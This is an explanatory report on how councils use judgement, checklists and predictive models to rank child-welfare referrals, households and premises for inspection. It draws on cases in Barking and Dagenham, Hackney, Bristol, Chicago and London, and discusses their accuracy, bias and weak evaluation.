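# Machine-learning triage in local authorities: ranking cases and inspections in social services

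## How councils decide who is visited first

Machine-learning triage in local government is the use of a statistical model, fitted to records of past cases, to help decide which people or premises staff deal with first. Triage means putting cases in order when staff cannot deal with all of them at once, and councils did it long before they had such models. A council, meaning a local authority or another local body with comparable duties, has more reports about children, requests for adult care and premises to inspect than its staff can handle. *Using predictive analytics in local public services*, a guide commissioned in December 2019 by the Local Government Association, the councils' membership body, describes a choice between spreading reduced resources more thinly and dealing only with the neediest cases. The second option requires someone to decide which cases are the neediest.

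### One referral, from first call to review

A referral is a report to social services that a child or adult may need help or protection. For example, a teacher in England might telephone the council about a seven-year-old girl who has twice come to school with bruises on her arm. The council then follows *Working Together to Safeguard Children 2026*, the government's statutory guidance of March 2026, from which councils should depart only in exceptional circumstances.

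After the council acknowledges a call about a child, a supervisor or manager with a social work qualification decides what kind of response it needs. The main tests for this threshold decision come from the Children Act 1989. Section 17 gives the council a general duty to support a child who is disabled, or whose health or development will suffer without services. Under the stricter test in section 47, the council must make enquiries and decide whether to act if it has reasonable cause to suspect that a child is suffering, or is likely to suffer, significant harm. The question of immediate danger comes before both tests. If a child has to be removed from home to keep them safe, the council, the police or the NSPCC (a children's charity with its own powers under the Act) must do it as soon as possible after the referral.

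Screening a case in means deciding that staff will investigate it, usually by a visit, and screening it out means deciding that they will not. If the supervisor screens the girl's case in, a lead practitioner takes it on and asks the teacher what she saw and why it worried her. The lead practitioner also tells the family how the assessment will run and when to expect a decision, unless telling them would endanger the child or a police investigation. The lead practitioner then collects what the school, the doctor and the police know, and visits the home "as needed". The assessment should finish within 45 working days (nine weeks) of the referral. If it takes longer, the lead practitioner should record why. Help for the family can start before the assessment ends.

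The assessment leads to a plan that names services and actions, followed by a series of reviews. Parents in neglect cases can make small improvements that do not last, so under the guidance reviewers judge whether the change is sufficient and sustained. If section 47 enquiries confirm a serious concern, the agencies meet in a child protection conference, and the girl may become the subject of a child protection plan. A court may eventually place her in care. Entry into care is clearly recorded, and designers of models have often tried to predict it.

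The law requires councils to respond to immediate danger first, to enquire when they have reasonable cause to suspect significant harm, and to complete assessments within a time limit. Staff decide much of the remaining order. Under the guidance, they should see a child "as soon as possible" once they decide that a referral needs further assessment. This is sensible advice for any one child, but it gives staff little help in deciding whom to visit first when many children are waiting.

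### A thousand referrals and a hundred visits

Suppose a council has 1,000 referrals and enough staff for 100 visits. The 1,000 exclude children in immediate danger, because the council must act on those cases regardless of its other work. Staff may telephone the other 900 families, ask a school to keep watch, pass them to a community service or close the referral. But these families won't be visited, at least not yet, and adding one of them to the 100 means removing another.

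Under section 47, the council must decide for each child separately whether it has reasonable cause to suspect significant harm. A ranking only puts the referrals in order. If 150 of the thousand met the section 47 test, the council would owe enquiries in all 150, and the girl at number 130 would have the same legal claim as the child at number 3. A hundred visits would then be too few, whether people or a statistical model ranked the referrals. If only 60 met the test, the remaining 40 visits would go to families whom the council has no section 47 duty to investigate.

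Adult social care has the same shortage, though at a slower pace. People wait for an assessment of whether they need help at home or a place in a care home, and a manager has to decide, for example, whether a woman just out of hospital comes before a man whose wife can no longer lift him. Inspection teams work from lists of restaurants or rented houses. They return to the same places, so an inspector often knows what the last visit found, whereas a first referral about a child may arrive with no history.

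### Ranking by judgement, discussion and checklist

Without a model, councils ordinarily rely on professional judgement. The supervisor reads the referral, checks whether the council already knows the family, and weighs the injury, the child's age and who else lives in the house. *Working Together to Safeguard Children 2026* states that "No system can fully eliminate harm" and that understanding harm takes "judgement and balance". Its main remedy is to involve more people. Colleagues from other agencies should add to the lead practitioner's analysis and challenge it, and a qualified supervisor or manager should review decisions about how much harm a child faces. Practitioners should also revisit their assumptions when new facts come in. The guidance warns them about one bias in particular, wanting to think the best of adults and hoping they will overcome their difficulties.

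Some agencies add a written checklist. *Screening Of Child Maltreatment Claims In Kentucky*, a Kentucky Legislative Research Commission report dated October 2026, describes one that a state agency, not a local council, uses to sort reports of abuse and neglect. To accept a report, staff consider the child's age, whether they can locate the child, whether the case meets a requirement about caretakers, and the type of maltreatment alleged. An intake tool then takes them through pre-screening, grounds for automatically screening out a report, the allegations themselves and a preliminary decision. Consultation follows before the final decision, so the checklist still leaves room for judgement. Staff repeat much the same sequence to decide how quickly someone must respond.

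Checklists can make decisions more consistent without making them more accurate. The Kentucky Legislative Research Commission discusses common criticisms, including that the screening criteria are narrower than the statute, that repeated reports about a child are not linked, and that the neglect questions do not distinguish neglect from poverty. If those criticisms are right, two members of staff could apply the tool perfectly, agree every time, and still turn away a child whom the statute covers.

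How far staff agree when they rank cases by judgement is harder to establish than how they should rank them. Some variation is deliberate. Local partners set their own criteria for help and protection, so two councils may treat the same telephone call differently without either being wrong. Some variation probably comes from the records. *Data and digital maturity in children's social care* (2026), a Local Government Association survey of English authorities, found that in half of them social workers could enter information directly into the case system during a visit. In another 32% they had to transfer it afterwards, and in 17% they collected it first and typed it in later. Only 49% of authorities collected a child's NHS number, which helps staff match records between agencies, in all their social care cases. A supervisor who is missing last week's notes, or who sees only one of two records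 on the same family, may rank a case differently from a better-informed colleague.

None of this directly measures how often supervisors agree. To measure that, a council would give the same set of referrals to several supervisors who do not confer, and count how often they pick the same families. The review that the guidance requires is no substitute, because the reviewer normally knows what the first person decided. The 2026 survey did not cover whether councils run such tests. On this evidence, the procedure that staff follow is well described, but its error rate is unknown. Suppliers who claim that a model beats the staff, and critics who claim the reverse, both need a figure for the staff on the same cases.

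### Checklists, learned models and language models

A simple checklist is a fixed procedure, meaning a rule written down in advance that anyone can apply to the facts by hand and get the same answer. Suppose the imagined council gives three points for an injury, two for a child under one, and one for each earlier referral in the past year, and visits the highest totals first. If the girl with the bruises was referred twice in the past year, she gets three points for the injury and two for the referrals, and her mother could check that the total is five. The procedure fixes how the answers are turned into a total, but answering still takes judgement, and people may disagree about whether a faint mark counts as an injury.

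In a learned model nobody chooses the points. The Local Government Association's guide to predictive analytics describes the method as training a computer program on existing data and outcomes, so that it finds patterns which it then applies to new cases. In practice analysts gather some thousands of closed referrals, each with the facts that staff had at the time and a record of what happened later. They choose a target, which is the recorded event that the model is to predict, such as the child's removal into care within two years. Software then adjusts the weight on each fact until the model's outputs fit those past results as closely as it can make them. In the simplest kind of model the calculation for a new case looks much like the checklist:

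score = (w₁ × x₁) + (w₂ × x₂) + … + (wₙ × xₙ)

Each x is a fact about the referral, such as the number of earlier referrals or whether the record shows an injury (1 if it does, 0 if not), and each w is a weight fitted to the past cases. The result is a risk score, which staff can use to put cases in order. If the council used six such weights and published them, the girl's mother could still do the sum. The score would differ from a checklist in where its weights came from. A committee can explain why it gave an injury three points, but the reason for a fitted weight is that it matched what happened to other families. With thousands of weights, or hundreds of branching rules, she could not practically do the sum, and staff may not be able to understand the ranking either.

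Any way of choosing the hundred families, including a supervisor's judgement, can produce two kinds of error. A false alarm is a case flagged as high risk in which the predicted event does not happen, and a missed case is an unflagged one in which it does. The imagined council's false alarms are among the 100 families it visits, and its missed cases are among the 900 it does not. The Local Government Association's guide illustrates both errors with breast screening, where some healthy women are told they may have cancer and some cancers go undetected. It points out that in children's services an unnecessary intervention puts a family under stress and uses staff time that another family needed.

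A language model works differently from either tool. Its developers train it on very large amounts of text to produce text in response. A social worker can use it to get a one-page summary of a long case file or draft notes from a recording of a home visit. Nobody has trained it to predict an outcome such as removal into care, and its summaries do not rank families. A summary can still affect who is visited first, because a supervisor who reads nothing else will miss an earlier injury that it leaves out. If staff ask the model to grade each referral for urgency, they are using it for triage, and false alarms and missed cases matter as much as they do for any risk score.

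### What English councils mean when they report using AI

The most recent national figures come from a survey that the Local Government Association ran with the Department for Education and other partners between 13 November and 14 December 2025. The results were published in July 2026. Of 151 eligible authorities, 110 responded, and 87 of those (79%) answered yes when asked whether their children's services team was using AI for any work, tasks or processes. Because the question covered any use of AI, the result does not show that four-fifths of councils use algorithms to decide which families to visit.

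The question was broad. Its definition of AI gave as examples generative systems, which create text or images, and predictive systems, which try to predict an outcome, so a council with either a risk model or a writing assistant would have answered yes. A follow-up question asked which tools they used. Of the 87 authorities, 83 named Microsoft Copilot, a general office assistant that comes with software most councils already have. Forty-six named Magic Notes, which drafts social workers' notes from recorded conversations, and eight named Minute, a government-built tool for writing up meetings. A few used ChatGPT or Gemini. The questionnaire's list of named tools included no product for ranking cases. Seven authorities reported an in-house product and 16 reported something else. Some of those may be risk models, but the published tables do not describe them.

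Other answers give only indirect evidence of how many councils use predictive models. One authority reported using Xantura, a supplier of predictive systems to councils, to process children's data. Eleven rated their service design as "advanced", a level whose description includes predictive analytics that support decisions. Some of the eleven may not have working models, because the description also covers several other things and the survey told respondents who fell between two levels to choose the higher. Thirty-seven authorities had staff who used statistical analysis, such as regression, on children's services data in their daily work, and about half of those authorities described the staff as partially trained or untrained in it. A council can buy a model without having staff who could build one, but it would then have trouble checking it.

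Only 4% of the authorities surveyed had an AI strategy specific to children's services, and the Local Government Association concludes that governance has not kept pace with use. However, a further 38% had a strategy for the whole authority that covered the service, 46% were writing one, and 74% already had guidance for staff on using AI. The results may make authorities look slightly better than they are, because 32% of those that did not respond had a "requires improvement" rating from Ofsted, the inspectorate for children's services, compared with 15% of those that did. The survey did not measure how many English councils put a risk score on a referral before anyone decides whether to visit.

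## Systems that rank families and households

Councils and their suppliers use the phrase "predictive analytics" for at least four tasks, one of which is scoring new referrals. The people ranked differ from task to task, and so do the consequences of being ranked low.

### Four tasks that share a name

Models that screen new referrals rank children who have just been reported to social services. In the United States, Allegheny County in Pennsylvania and some counties in Colorado use such models. Staff are more likely to visit when the score is high and to screen the referral out when it is low. The worst error is failing to visit a child who was reported.

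A council can search joined records without anyone first calling about a family. It links the records of its housing, benefits, education and social care departments, often adds police data, and uses a model to score every household. Families ranked near the top may get an unexpected offer of help, or a social worker may read up on them without telling them. Families ranked lower carry on as before, usually unaware of the search. A false alarm does more harm here than in call screening, because it brings an official approach to a family nobody had reported.

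Some systems re-rank open cases, in which the family already has a social worker. New York City's child welfare agency, for instance, uses models to pick investigations for extra review. A senior colleague also reviews cases ranked near the top. Cases near the bottom stay with their usual worker and supervisor, so a low rank does less damage than it would at screening.

Ordering a waiting list means ranking people whom the council has already agreed to assess or help. Those at the bottom may wait indefinitely if new arrivals keep ranking above them.

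### OneView in Barking and Dagenham

Barking and Dagenham is an outer London borough of about 219,000 people, ranked the most deprived in the capital in 2019. In December 2018, its council agreed to buy OneView, a platform made by the software company Xantura and delivered by the consultancy EY. *Critical analytics?* (2024), by the Ada Lovelace Institute, is the fullest account of the platform's use in the borough. Researchers from the institute, which studies the social effects of data and AI, interviewed staff, followed their work online and read internal documents between May and September 2020.

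The council had signed 49 agreements to share data with Xantura, covering 1,418 types of entry from adult social care, children's social care, housing, revenues and benefits, and education. These included rent arrears, school details, social workers' case notes, religion and sexual orientation, though no resident would have had data under every heading. The software, which was meant to find families in difficulty, replaced names with codes that only the council could reverse, matched records belonging to the same person or household, and scanned case notes for words and tone that suggested risk. According to internal documents, it often misidentified households in hostels and shared houses.

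Frontline staff mainly received case summaries and alerts from OneView. A case summary was a page of text that combined what different departments knew about a family. Alerts arrived by email every week or fortnight with a link to the summary. Some alerts came from a search for children not currently known to social care. These were sent only if the model estimated the chance of statutory intervention within nine months (a child protection plan, for example) at above 80% and a triggering event, such as a school exclusion, had happened. Other models re-ranked open cases by estimating whether a family would move to a more or less serious level of intervention. A housing model estimated who was likely to present as homeless within two months.

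An alert differs somewhat from a ranking because a supervisor can read further down a ranked list when staff have time, whereas the alert system sent no email about a child whom the model scored at 79%.

When the council tested its predictions on old records, using data from January 2019, it found that 88% of the alerts one model would have sent concerned children who later entered care. This figure, the model's precision, leaves out children who entered care without triggering an alert, and a high threshold tends to increase their number. The Ada Lovelace Institute did not set out to measure accuracy or outcomes, but its researchers reported finding no evidence, at that early stage, that the predictions or summaries had improved results for residents, and most of the frontline children's staff they interviewed valued neither.

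Alerts from the children's models ran from September 2019 to January 2020. Those from the homelessness model ran from July 2019 until April 2020, when the council paused the model because of the pandemic and a shortage of staff time. In a foreword dated June 2024, the council's chief executive, Fiona Taylor, wrote that it had since bought the platform again with a different methodology. She also wrote that the council was looking to use advanced analytics in future to find people who would benefit from early help, which suggests that the summaries and dashboards had outlasted the predictions. It is unclear whether OneView still runs there in 2026.

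### Hackney's Early Help Profiling System

Xantura had already tried searching joined records in Hackney, across London. According to Hackney Citizen's *Town Hall drops pilot programme profiling families without their knowledge*, the council paid the company £361,400 over four years for the Early Help Profiling System, of which £91,400 came from an innovation fund run by London Councils, the boroughs' joint body. The system drew on each child's history of social care referrals and on records of school exclusion, truancy, youth offending, domestic abuse, antisocial behaviour and earlier help. It also held data on whether families received benefits. It was meant to alert social workers to families that might need support before a crisis.

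The families did not know. In 2015 the council answered a freedom-of-information request by saying that telling them could prejudice the process.

Over the whole pilot, the system identified seven children who would benefit from early help and whom the council had not known about. The council ran the alerts alongside its normal work and did not act on them, so none of the seven got help because of an alert. This was a cautious way to run a trial, and it could have produced a good test if the council had waited a year and compared how many flagged and unflagged children had come to need help. If it did, the results are not public. When a university research project asked councils for such documents, Hackney withheld its evaluation reports on grounds of commercial confidentiality, according to *Freedom of Information Requests on the Use of Data Analytics* by Gillies, Gardner and colleagues.

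Hackney ended its pilot of Xantura's system in 2019. The council said the available data was more limited than it had expected and too uneven in quality to yield useful insights. *Early Help Profiling System*, an entry in the trade magazine CYP Now, had claimed that the product could save each council £1.3 million a year, and listed Southwark and Thurrock as the other trial sites. Southwark also dropped the system, and the document it released to Gillies and colleagues described poor accuracy.

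### Bristol's Think Family Database

Bristol built its own system through Insight Bristol, a joint data team that the city council and Avon and Somerset Police set up in 2015. The database was working by 2016 and covers about 55,000 families, according to Bristol City Council's *Insight Bristol*. Its records come from the council's own services, the police, the NHS, two government departments and Barnardo's, a children's charity. Social workers, youth justice workers and education welfare officers can look up a family and see who else is involved with it, and schools see a less detailed version through an app. In a presentation, the team's head, Gary Davies, reported around 5,000 searches a month (Davies 2020).

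The team also used the database to build separate models that scored children for the risk of sexual exploitation, criminal exploitation and becoming NEET (not in education, employment or training). Bristol City Council said the sexual exploitation score combined two parts. Analysts first added up known warning signs in police data, such as episodes of going missing. They then used a model fitted to children whom key workers had identified as exploited, which scored other children by how closely their wider records resembled those cases. Wilding and Burgess report in *Police built a sprawling crime-prediction machine. Some results couldn't be trusted* that Barnardo's supplied anonymised data on about 1,000 abused children for the work. Persistent absence from school, mental health concerns and links to other people thought vulnerable or dangerous all raised a child's score.

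The model was meant to find children whom services had overlooked. But Davies told Wilding and Burgess that most of the children with the highest scores already had social workers or family workers, and that "most of the output told you what you already knew".

The scores then got worse because the models lost the school, housing and health information they had depended on. The police wanted to use the same models across all five council areas in their territory, but could not get the other councils to agree to share data, so they switched to police records alone. One member of staff complained by email that recent victims of sexual offences were scoring below burglars. Another described emailing colleagues about each of 30 listed names, but more or less giving up because it took so much time. A third said that girls who were being criminally exploited did not appear on the list, and that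 "we don't talk about them cause they don't fit". Once staff use the list to decide whom to discuss, a low rank can leave a family worse off, which a search is not supposed to do.

Social Finance, a non-profit commissioned by the council, reviewed the whole project in 2023. The Bristol Cable's *Bristol data tools risked wrongly flagging victims and suspects* (2026) reports that the reviewers thought the database could lead to timelier responses but called the risk scores its "weakest element". They could not test the models because nobody could find the source code or the list of variables. The council judged the two exploitation models "not fit for operational use" and shut them down. The Bristol Cable's *Surveillance isn't safeguarding* (2026) dates the shutdown to May 2023, citing a freedom-of-information disclosure. Neither the council nor the police appears to hold a record explaining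 the decision.

The project had won a public-sector transformation award much earlier, in 2019, and an entry published by OPSI, the OECD's observatory of innovation in government, had praised its collaboration and transparency. The council's web page still reports the Social Finance review's favourable findings but leaves out its criticism of the scores.

The database and the NEET model both remain in use in 2026. To make the NEET model, analysts looked at the earlier records of 17-year-olds who were firmly out of education and work, and applied that profile to current pupils. Pupils with high scores may get support from the council's post-16 team. The prediction is easier to check than one about exploitation, because the council finds out within a few years which pupils left school without education or work to go to. The council gives no figures for how often the model is right.

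### Adult social care

In an adult care pilot described in the Local Government Association's guide of about 2020, Hertfordshire County Council in England fitted motion and climate sensors in 200 single-person households whose occupants had volunteered. A model was trained on past sensor readings from periods when residents fell ill, then used to detect similar patterns that might indicate a fall, dementia or the start of a urinary tract infection. Each detection sent an alert to a social worker, who decided what to do. Catching an infection early can mean antibiotics at home instead of a hospital stay.

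The only accuracy figure in the guide is about 80%, for detecting a second person in the house. The guide gives no rate of false alarms for illness and no comparison with similar people who had no sensors, and the "positive results" it mentions are the council's own. This evidence is enough to justify a larger trial, but it doesn't show that the sensors keep people out of hospital. The scheme also differs from Hackney's and Bristol's in that everyone it monitored had consented.

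Barking and Dagenham launched a model in February 2020 to identify adults at higher risk of hospital admission in the next six months. The council paused it two months later, while it was still in testing, which was too soon to learn whether the predicted admissions happened.

The same borough came closer to a ranked waiting list during the pandemic. A separate OneView module let staff filter residents by COVID-19 risk factors and decide whom to telephone first to offer support. Taylor writes that it allowed the council to reach thousands of people weeks before lists arrived from central government. Staff liked it, which the Ada Lovelace Institute attributes to its narrow purpose and to risk factors that staff could see and explain to others. The module relied little on prediction. It filtered people by visible factors, much as a checklist would, so staff could use it without having to trust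 weights fitted by a model. People lower on the list could also expect a call later, unlike families below an alert threshold.

### Why nobody has a reliable count

In about 2021 Gillies and colleagues sent freedom-of-information requests to councils across the UK, asking about past, present and planned use of data analytics, predictive analytics and automated systems in services for children and families. Of 149 English councils, 76 said they used data analytics. The researchers think the true figure must be far higher, because every council in the government's Troubled Families Programme had to link datasets to identify eligible households and claim payments.

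Some of the denials depend on definitions. Chester West answered no to every question after defining data analytics as automated processing with algorithms. Thurrock wrote that it used no data for predictive analytics or AI in children's services, and also denied making automated decisions, while Xantura's website presented it as a OneView customer. Both could be true, because Xantura's case study describes matched records, case summaries and lists of families with particular risks, all of which a council can buy without switching on a predictive model. Achieving for Children, a social enterprise that runs children's services for several councils, told the researchers that it had never used predictive analytics. The Local Government Association guide reports that the enterprise was building a model to flag safeguarding concerns from five years of case notes. Staff were still testing the model,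 so "never used" may have been literally correct, although the request also asked about intended use.

Other councils did not give a usable answer. Stockport said it would have to search 624 dashboard views by hand, and claimed the exemption for requests that cost too much. Oldham would not name the company building its predictive capacity. Tower Hamlets first replied "yes". Only after months of correspondence did it confirm that it used data analytics and predictive analytics, and it gave no further details.

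A list of software licences shows only which councils could run predictive models. Most councils that own Microsoft's business intelligence tools or Tableau, a similar product, use them to draw charts, though both can also run such models. A count can also miss systems because of how a request is worded. Gillies and colleagues asked about children's services, so they missed the Low Income Family Tracker, a widely used product that sorts households by how well they are coping financially.

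Published totals vary accordingly. The University of Bristol's *The (problematic) rise of predictive analytics in children's social care* cites 53 councils with predictive systems in child and family welfare, but doesn't name the study behind the number. Gillies and colleagues concluded that few councils used purpose-built models in child protection work, though many sorted and flagged families in other ways. Both could be true, since a model that flags families at risk of debt would count as a family welfare system but not as a child protection model. A more useful survey would leave out the technology and ask whether staff receive a list or score, whom it covers, and what they do for the people ranked highest.

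### Rising demand, scattered records and earlier help

Councils give three main reasons for wanting these systems. Taylor points to a real-terms cut of 27% in councils' core spending power since 2010, while needs have grown more complex. Davies stresses that records are scattered. A school may notice a child's rising absence, and the police may know that the same child has just witnessed domestic abuse. Either fact alone might not prompt action, but the two together would. Dorset County Council, in a case study that Gillies and colleagues quote, argues that early help gives children better results and costs much less in the long term than late help.

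The best-supported argument for these systems is that records are scattered. In the Local Government Association's survey of children's services, 51% of authorities named incompatible systems as a barrier to sharing data between their own departments, and 71% still received safeguarding data from partners as email attachments. Bristol's reviewers and Barking and Dagenham's frontline staff both saw value in having the records in one place. But joining records does not require scoring them, and Bristol has kept its database for three years without the exploitation models.

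The evidence for the claimed savings is much weaker. In its business case of December 2019, Barking and Dagenham predicted that OneView would save £1.132 million over three years in children's services. Only £55,000 of this would come from staff spending less time gathering information, assuming the work fell from 6 hours a case to 5.4. Another £300,000 would come from moving cases to lower levels of support, and the largest part, £777,000, from preventing needs that had not yet arisen. That part depended on OneView's predictions being right and the help that followed being effective. Another council document, written three months later, put the saving in staff effort at 40% instead of 10%, and neither document explained its figure.

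Some evidence from housing supports earlier help. Barking and Dagenham told the Local Government Association that the risk of homelessness had fallen among groups who received text alerts, compared with people outside the new system. The guide gives no numbers. The council had introduced flexible appointments at the same time, so the improvement may be due more to letting people choose when to come in than to the model that selected them. By mid-2020, a member of staff had told the Ada Lovelace Institute, "We know it's working but we don't know how", and said the council could not measure how many people had come in because of an alert and left with a good outcome.

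The difficulty is more fundamental in children's services. One frontline worker in the borough observed that serious incidents tend to involve children whom nobody had considered high-risk, which is the best reason to search at all. But a model can only score what is on file, and services generally have little on file about families they have overlooked. Hackney's seven children and Bristol's list of familiar names would be expected if this is the main obstacle. More data might help, which is consistent with Hackney's complaint that its data was limited and with how Bristol's scores collapsed after the police dropped the council's records. Collecting more would mean holding more information about families whom nobody has reported.

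In February 2026 the Ministry of Justice announced that it would use machine learning to identify at-risk children for early intervention, with technology that The Bristol Cable considers strikingly similar to Bristol's. To find out whether its scheme works better than Bristol's, the ministry would need to record from the start how many of the flagged children were unknown to services, how many of their families accepted help, and what happened to similar children whom the model did not flag.

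## Systems that schedule inspections of premises

Councils also use models to decide which restaurants, rented houses and other buildings to inspect first. The method is much the same as for referrals, except that the target is what an inspector found on a past visit, such as a serious breach of food hygiene rules. The features describe the premises and their surroundings, for example the type of business, earlier breaches and the time since the last visit. The model scores every place due for a visit, and a manager sends inspectors to the highest-scoring places first. In some schemes inspectors eventually visit every place, so the ranking affects only the date, but in others they only ever reach the places near the top of the list.

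### Chicago's restaurant model

Chicago has about three dozen inspectors for more than 15,000 food businesses, according to the city's *Food Inspection Forecasting*. Most get an unannounced routine visit twice a year. In 2015 the city's public health department began using a model to help set the order of those visits. The department published the code and the training data, and two university teams later reanalysed them.

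*Hindsight Analysis of the Chicago Food Inspection Forecasting Model* (Kannan, Shapiro and Bilgic, 2019) describes the model's design. The model predicts whether a visit will find at least one of 14 "critical" violations, which are immediate health hazards such as food kept at the wrong temperature. Inspectors had found at least one such violation in 14.1% of the 17,075 routine visits used for training. The model adds up weighted facts, like the formula for referrals given earlier, and converts the total into a probability. Ten of its 16 features cover factors such as past violations, alcohol and tobacco licences, the day's temperature and nearby burglaries. The other six show which group the inspector belongs to, and the city named these groups after colours to protect individuals.

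To test the model, the city let inspectors make 1,637 visits in their normal order in September and October 2014. They found critical violations at 258 places. Analysts then scored the same places and rearranged the visits on paper, keeping the number per day unchanged. The inspectors had found 141 of the 258 (55%) in the first half of their visits, and in the rearranged order they would have found 178 (69%). On average, inspectors would have found the violations about seven and a half days sooner. The effect varied widely, with a standard deviation of 25 days, and the model moved some of the restaurants with violations to a later date.

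The inspectors had no scores, so the scores could not have influenced what they found. But the test assumed that a restaurant would get the same result on any day in the two months. Kannan and colleagues doubt this because they found that two common temperature-related violations were more frequent in summer.

The main criticism of the model is how much its predictions depend on the inspectors. In the training data, the strictest group of inspectors found critical violations in 41% of its visits and the most lenient in 2.4%. The model gave the strictest group a weight of 1.555, which multiplies the odds of a violation by about 4.7 (e^1.555). A critical violation at the last visit multiplies them by only about 1.5. The predicted odds for a restaurant linked to the strictest group are about 17 times those for an otherwise identical restaurant linked to the most lenient group. In the test, the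 model put all 99 restaurants linked to the strictest group among the first 234 visits, although 56 of them turned out to have no critical violation.

In *Fair Decision-Making for Food Inspections*, Singh, Shah and colleagues (2021) checked whether the strictest inspectors simply had the dirtiest restaurants by looking at restaurants that more than one group had visited. The rates there were almost unchanged, at 40% for the strictest group and 2.5% for the most lenient, so the difference came mainly from the inspectors. Kannan and colleagues take the feature to record the inspector who made the last visit, while Singh and colleagues, like the city, take it to record the one assigned to the next. On the second reading, the model partly predicts how strict the next inspector will be.

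This affects diners because inspectors tend to work in particular parts of the city. Singh and colleagues reran the simulation over 16 two-month periods. In the inspectors' own order, inspectors found violations at about the same time on average in all nine areas of Chicago. In the model's order, they found violations earlier than average in four areas and at least ten days later than average in two. Much of the gain in the favoured areas came from making all their inspections earlier, whether or not the restaurants were dirty.

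Retraining the model without the inspector features reduced the gaps between groups of inspectors, but the remaining features still carried some of the same information. It was simpler and more effective to have each group keep its own list of restaurants and use the scores only to order that list. This made the timing more even across areas but lost some of the speed. It also avoided an impossible timetable in which the strictest inspectors made all their visits first while their colleagues waited.

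It is unclear whether the model has found violations sooner in live use. Kannan and colleagues reasoned that if it had, inspectors answering complaints would find fewer violations after 2015, or at least no more. Those inspectors found more, as did inspectors on routine visits. City staff told the researchers that changes to the inspection programme, made after feedback from the state health department, could explain the increase. The improvement of about a week comes from a simulation, and some of it reflects which inspector visited which premises.

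A better prediction also achieves little if inspectors do not follow it. *Decision authority and the returns to algorithms* (Kim, Glaeser and colleagues, 2024) evaluated a pilot of two models in an inspections department. Both predicted substantially better than existing practice, but decisions did not improve because inspectors often overrode the recommendations.

### Unlicensed shared housing in London

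London's attempt to find unlicensed shared housing went worse. A house in multiple occupation (HMO) is a home shared by people from more than one household. At the time, an HMO needed a licence if the building had at least three storeys and housed five or more people sharing facilities. *Piloting the London Office of Data Analytics* (2017), a report by the innovation foundation Nesta, estimates that some boroughs had as many as 15,000 HMOs, of which perhaps 10–20% were correctly licensed. Nesta worked with the Greater London Authority (GLA, the city's regional government), 12 borough councils and the company ASI Data Science to find the unlicensed ones.

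The boroughs knew of some houses that were definitely HMOs, but had few records of houses that definitely were not. Undiscovered HMOs were therefore mixed in with ordinary homes in the data. ASI judged each model by whether it recognised at least half of the known HMOs and whether it flagged few enough properties for staff to visit, ideally about 1% of the borough's total. Westminster's prototype recognised half and flagged only 671 properties. Four of its 40 features accounted for 90% of its predictive power. These figures were encouraging, but inspectors still had to visit the flagged houses to find out how many were unlicensed HMOs.

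Only four of the 12 boroughs got that far. In four others the model flagged too many properties, and two had too few known HMOs to train a model. One borough supplied insufficient data, and another supplied none.

Before the visits began, Nesta explained in *London Office of Data Analytics pilot* that boroughs could not judge the model just by comparing its hit rate (the share of visits that find an HMO) with their past performance, because the season or the inspectors' skill might have changed. Inspectors were therefore to visit addresses from two lists, one produced by the model and one by the usual methods, without knowing which list an address came from. This meant doubling the number of inspections in some boroughs, and staff could not keep to the design. They checked only the model's addresses and found no licensable HMOs.

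Without the second list, nobody can say whether the usual methods would have found any in the same weeks. Nesta also does not report how many addresses the boroughs visited, so it is hard to tell whether the model was bad or the trial was too small. But the pilot does show that a good score on known cases can be a poor guide to the results of actual visits.

Barking and Dagenham then rebuilt its model. Its analysts had noticed that about 50 of the borough's roughly 300 known HMOs were new flats on a single site, which had skewed the first version, so they removed them. The strongest predictors in the new model were the number of habitable rooms, occupancy, turnover of registered voters and council tax reductions. The address with the highest score proved to be an unlicensed HMO, a promising result but only a single case. The GLA later won £205,375 of government funding, and *MD2416 Pan-London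 HMO identifier tool* proposed using part of it to buy a tool for the whole city.

### A national tool for first food inspections

Britain's Food Standards Agency had a model built for councils in England, Wales and Northern Ireland. During the pandemic, many new food businesses registered, and the queue for first inspections grew. According to the agency's *Food Hygiene Rating Scheme*, an entry in the government's register of algorithms, the model predicted each waiting business's hygiene rating, from 0 to 5, and the probability that it complied with the rules. Council staff could see the results as a table or a map.

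A business awaiting its first inspection has no record of violations, which makes it more like a first referral about a child than like a restaurant in Chicago. The model therefore used about 120 other descriptors, including the type of business, its opening hours and census data about the area. *Algorithm to suggest food inspections abandoned* (2024), a blog post based on freedom-of-information disclosures, reports that the descriptors included residents' country of birth and language. They also appear to have included whether an outlet served Chinese, Asian, Middle Eastern or Indian food. A new restaurant could therefore move up the list because of its cuisine or the people who lived nearby.

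Fifteen councils tried the tool for six weeks in 2022, in a trial that cost £100,000. The Food Standards Agency then shelved it. According to the blog post, the agency was concerned about bias against certain types of business, and many councils had found their own ways of dealing with the queue. The agency's *Developing an AI-based Proof of Concept that prioritises businesses*, a case study from June 2023, attributes the decision only to "multiple reasons and competing priorities". The case study describes fairness checks, but neither it nor the register entry gives an accuracy figure.

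The shortage of inspectors has continued. The magazine Food Safety has since reported a backlog of 95,000 overdue inspections in the three countries, of which 871 were at high-risk businesses. If the high-risk label is reliable, councils can already identify the most urgent 1% of overdue inspections without a new model.

### Why premises are easier to rank than families

When an inspector visits a restaurant, the council learns the same day whether the predicted violation was there. Chicago needed only two months to collect 258 violations for its test. A model that predicts whether a child will be removed into care within two years takes two years to check. Even then the result is ambiguous, because staff may have prevented the removal by helping the family. Kannan and colleagues also make this comparison, noting that hotline staff deciding which reports of child abuse to investigate have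 to predict what would happen if nobody acted.

A needless inspection of premises also does less harm than a needless visit from children's services, which is hard on a family and may leave parents wary of asking for help later. The inspector loses an hour or two, and the owner is inconvenienced. In Chicago, the restaurant was due a routine visit anyway, so a false alarm only brought it forward. Shared housing falls between the two, because the inspector enters people's homes.

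### Strict inspectors, complaints and places nobody visits

An inspection gives a quick answer, but that answer can be wrong. Inspectors in Chicago recorded critical violations at very different rates in the same restaurants. A low rate does not prove that an inspector was careless, because, as Singh and colleagues note, some may prefer to teach the owner and get the problem fixed during the visit. *Beyond Ads* (2021), a paper on decision-making algorithms in public policy, warns that a model trained on such results may send more resources to the areas with the strictest inspectors. Inspection results there could then seem to confirm the model's ranking. An inspector who notices that a restaurant has been scheduled early may also guess why and look harder.

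Recorded violations are themselves an uncertain proxy for danger to diners. Singh and colleagues cite a Seattle-area study that found more outbreaks of illness at restaurants with poor inspection scores, and a study in Miami-Dade County that found no such link.

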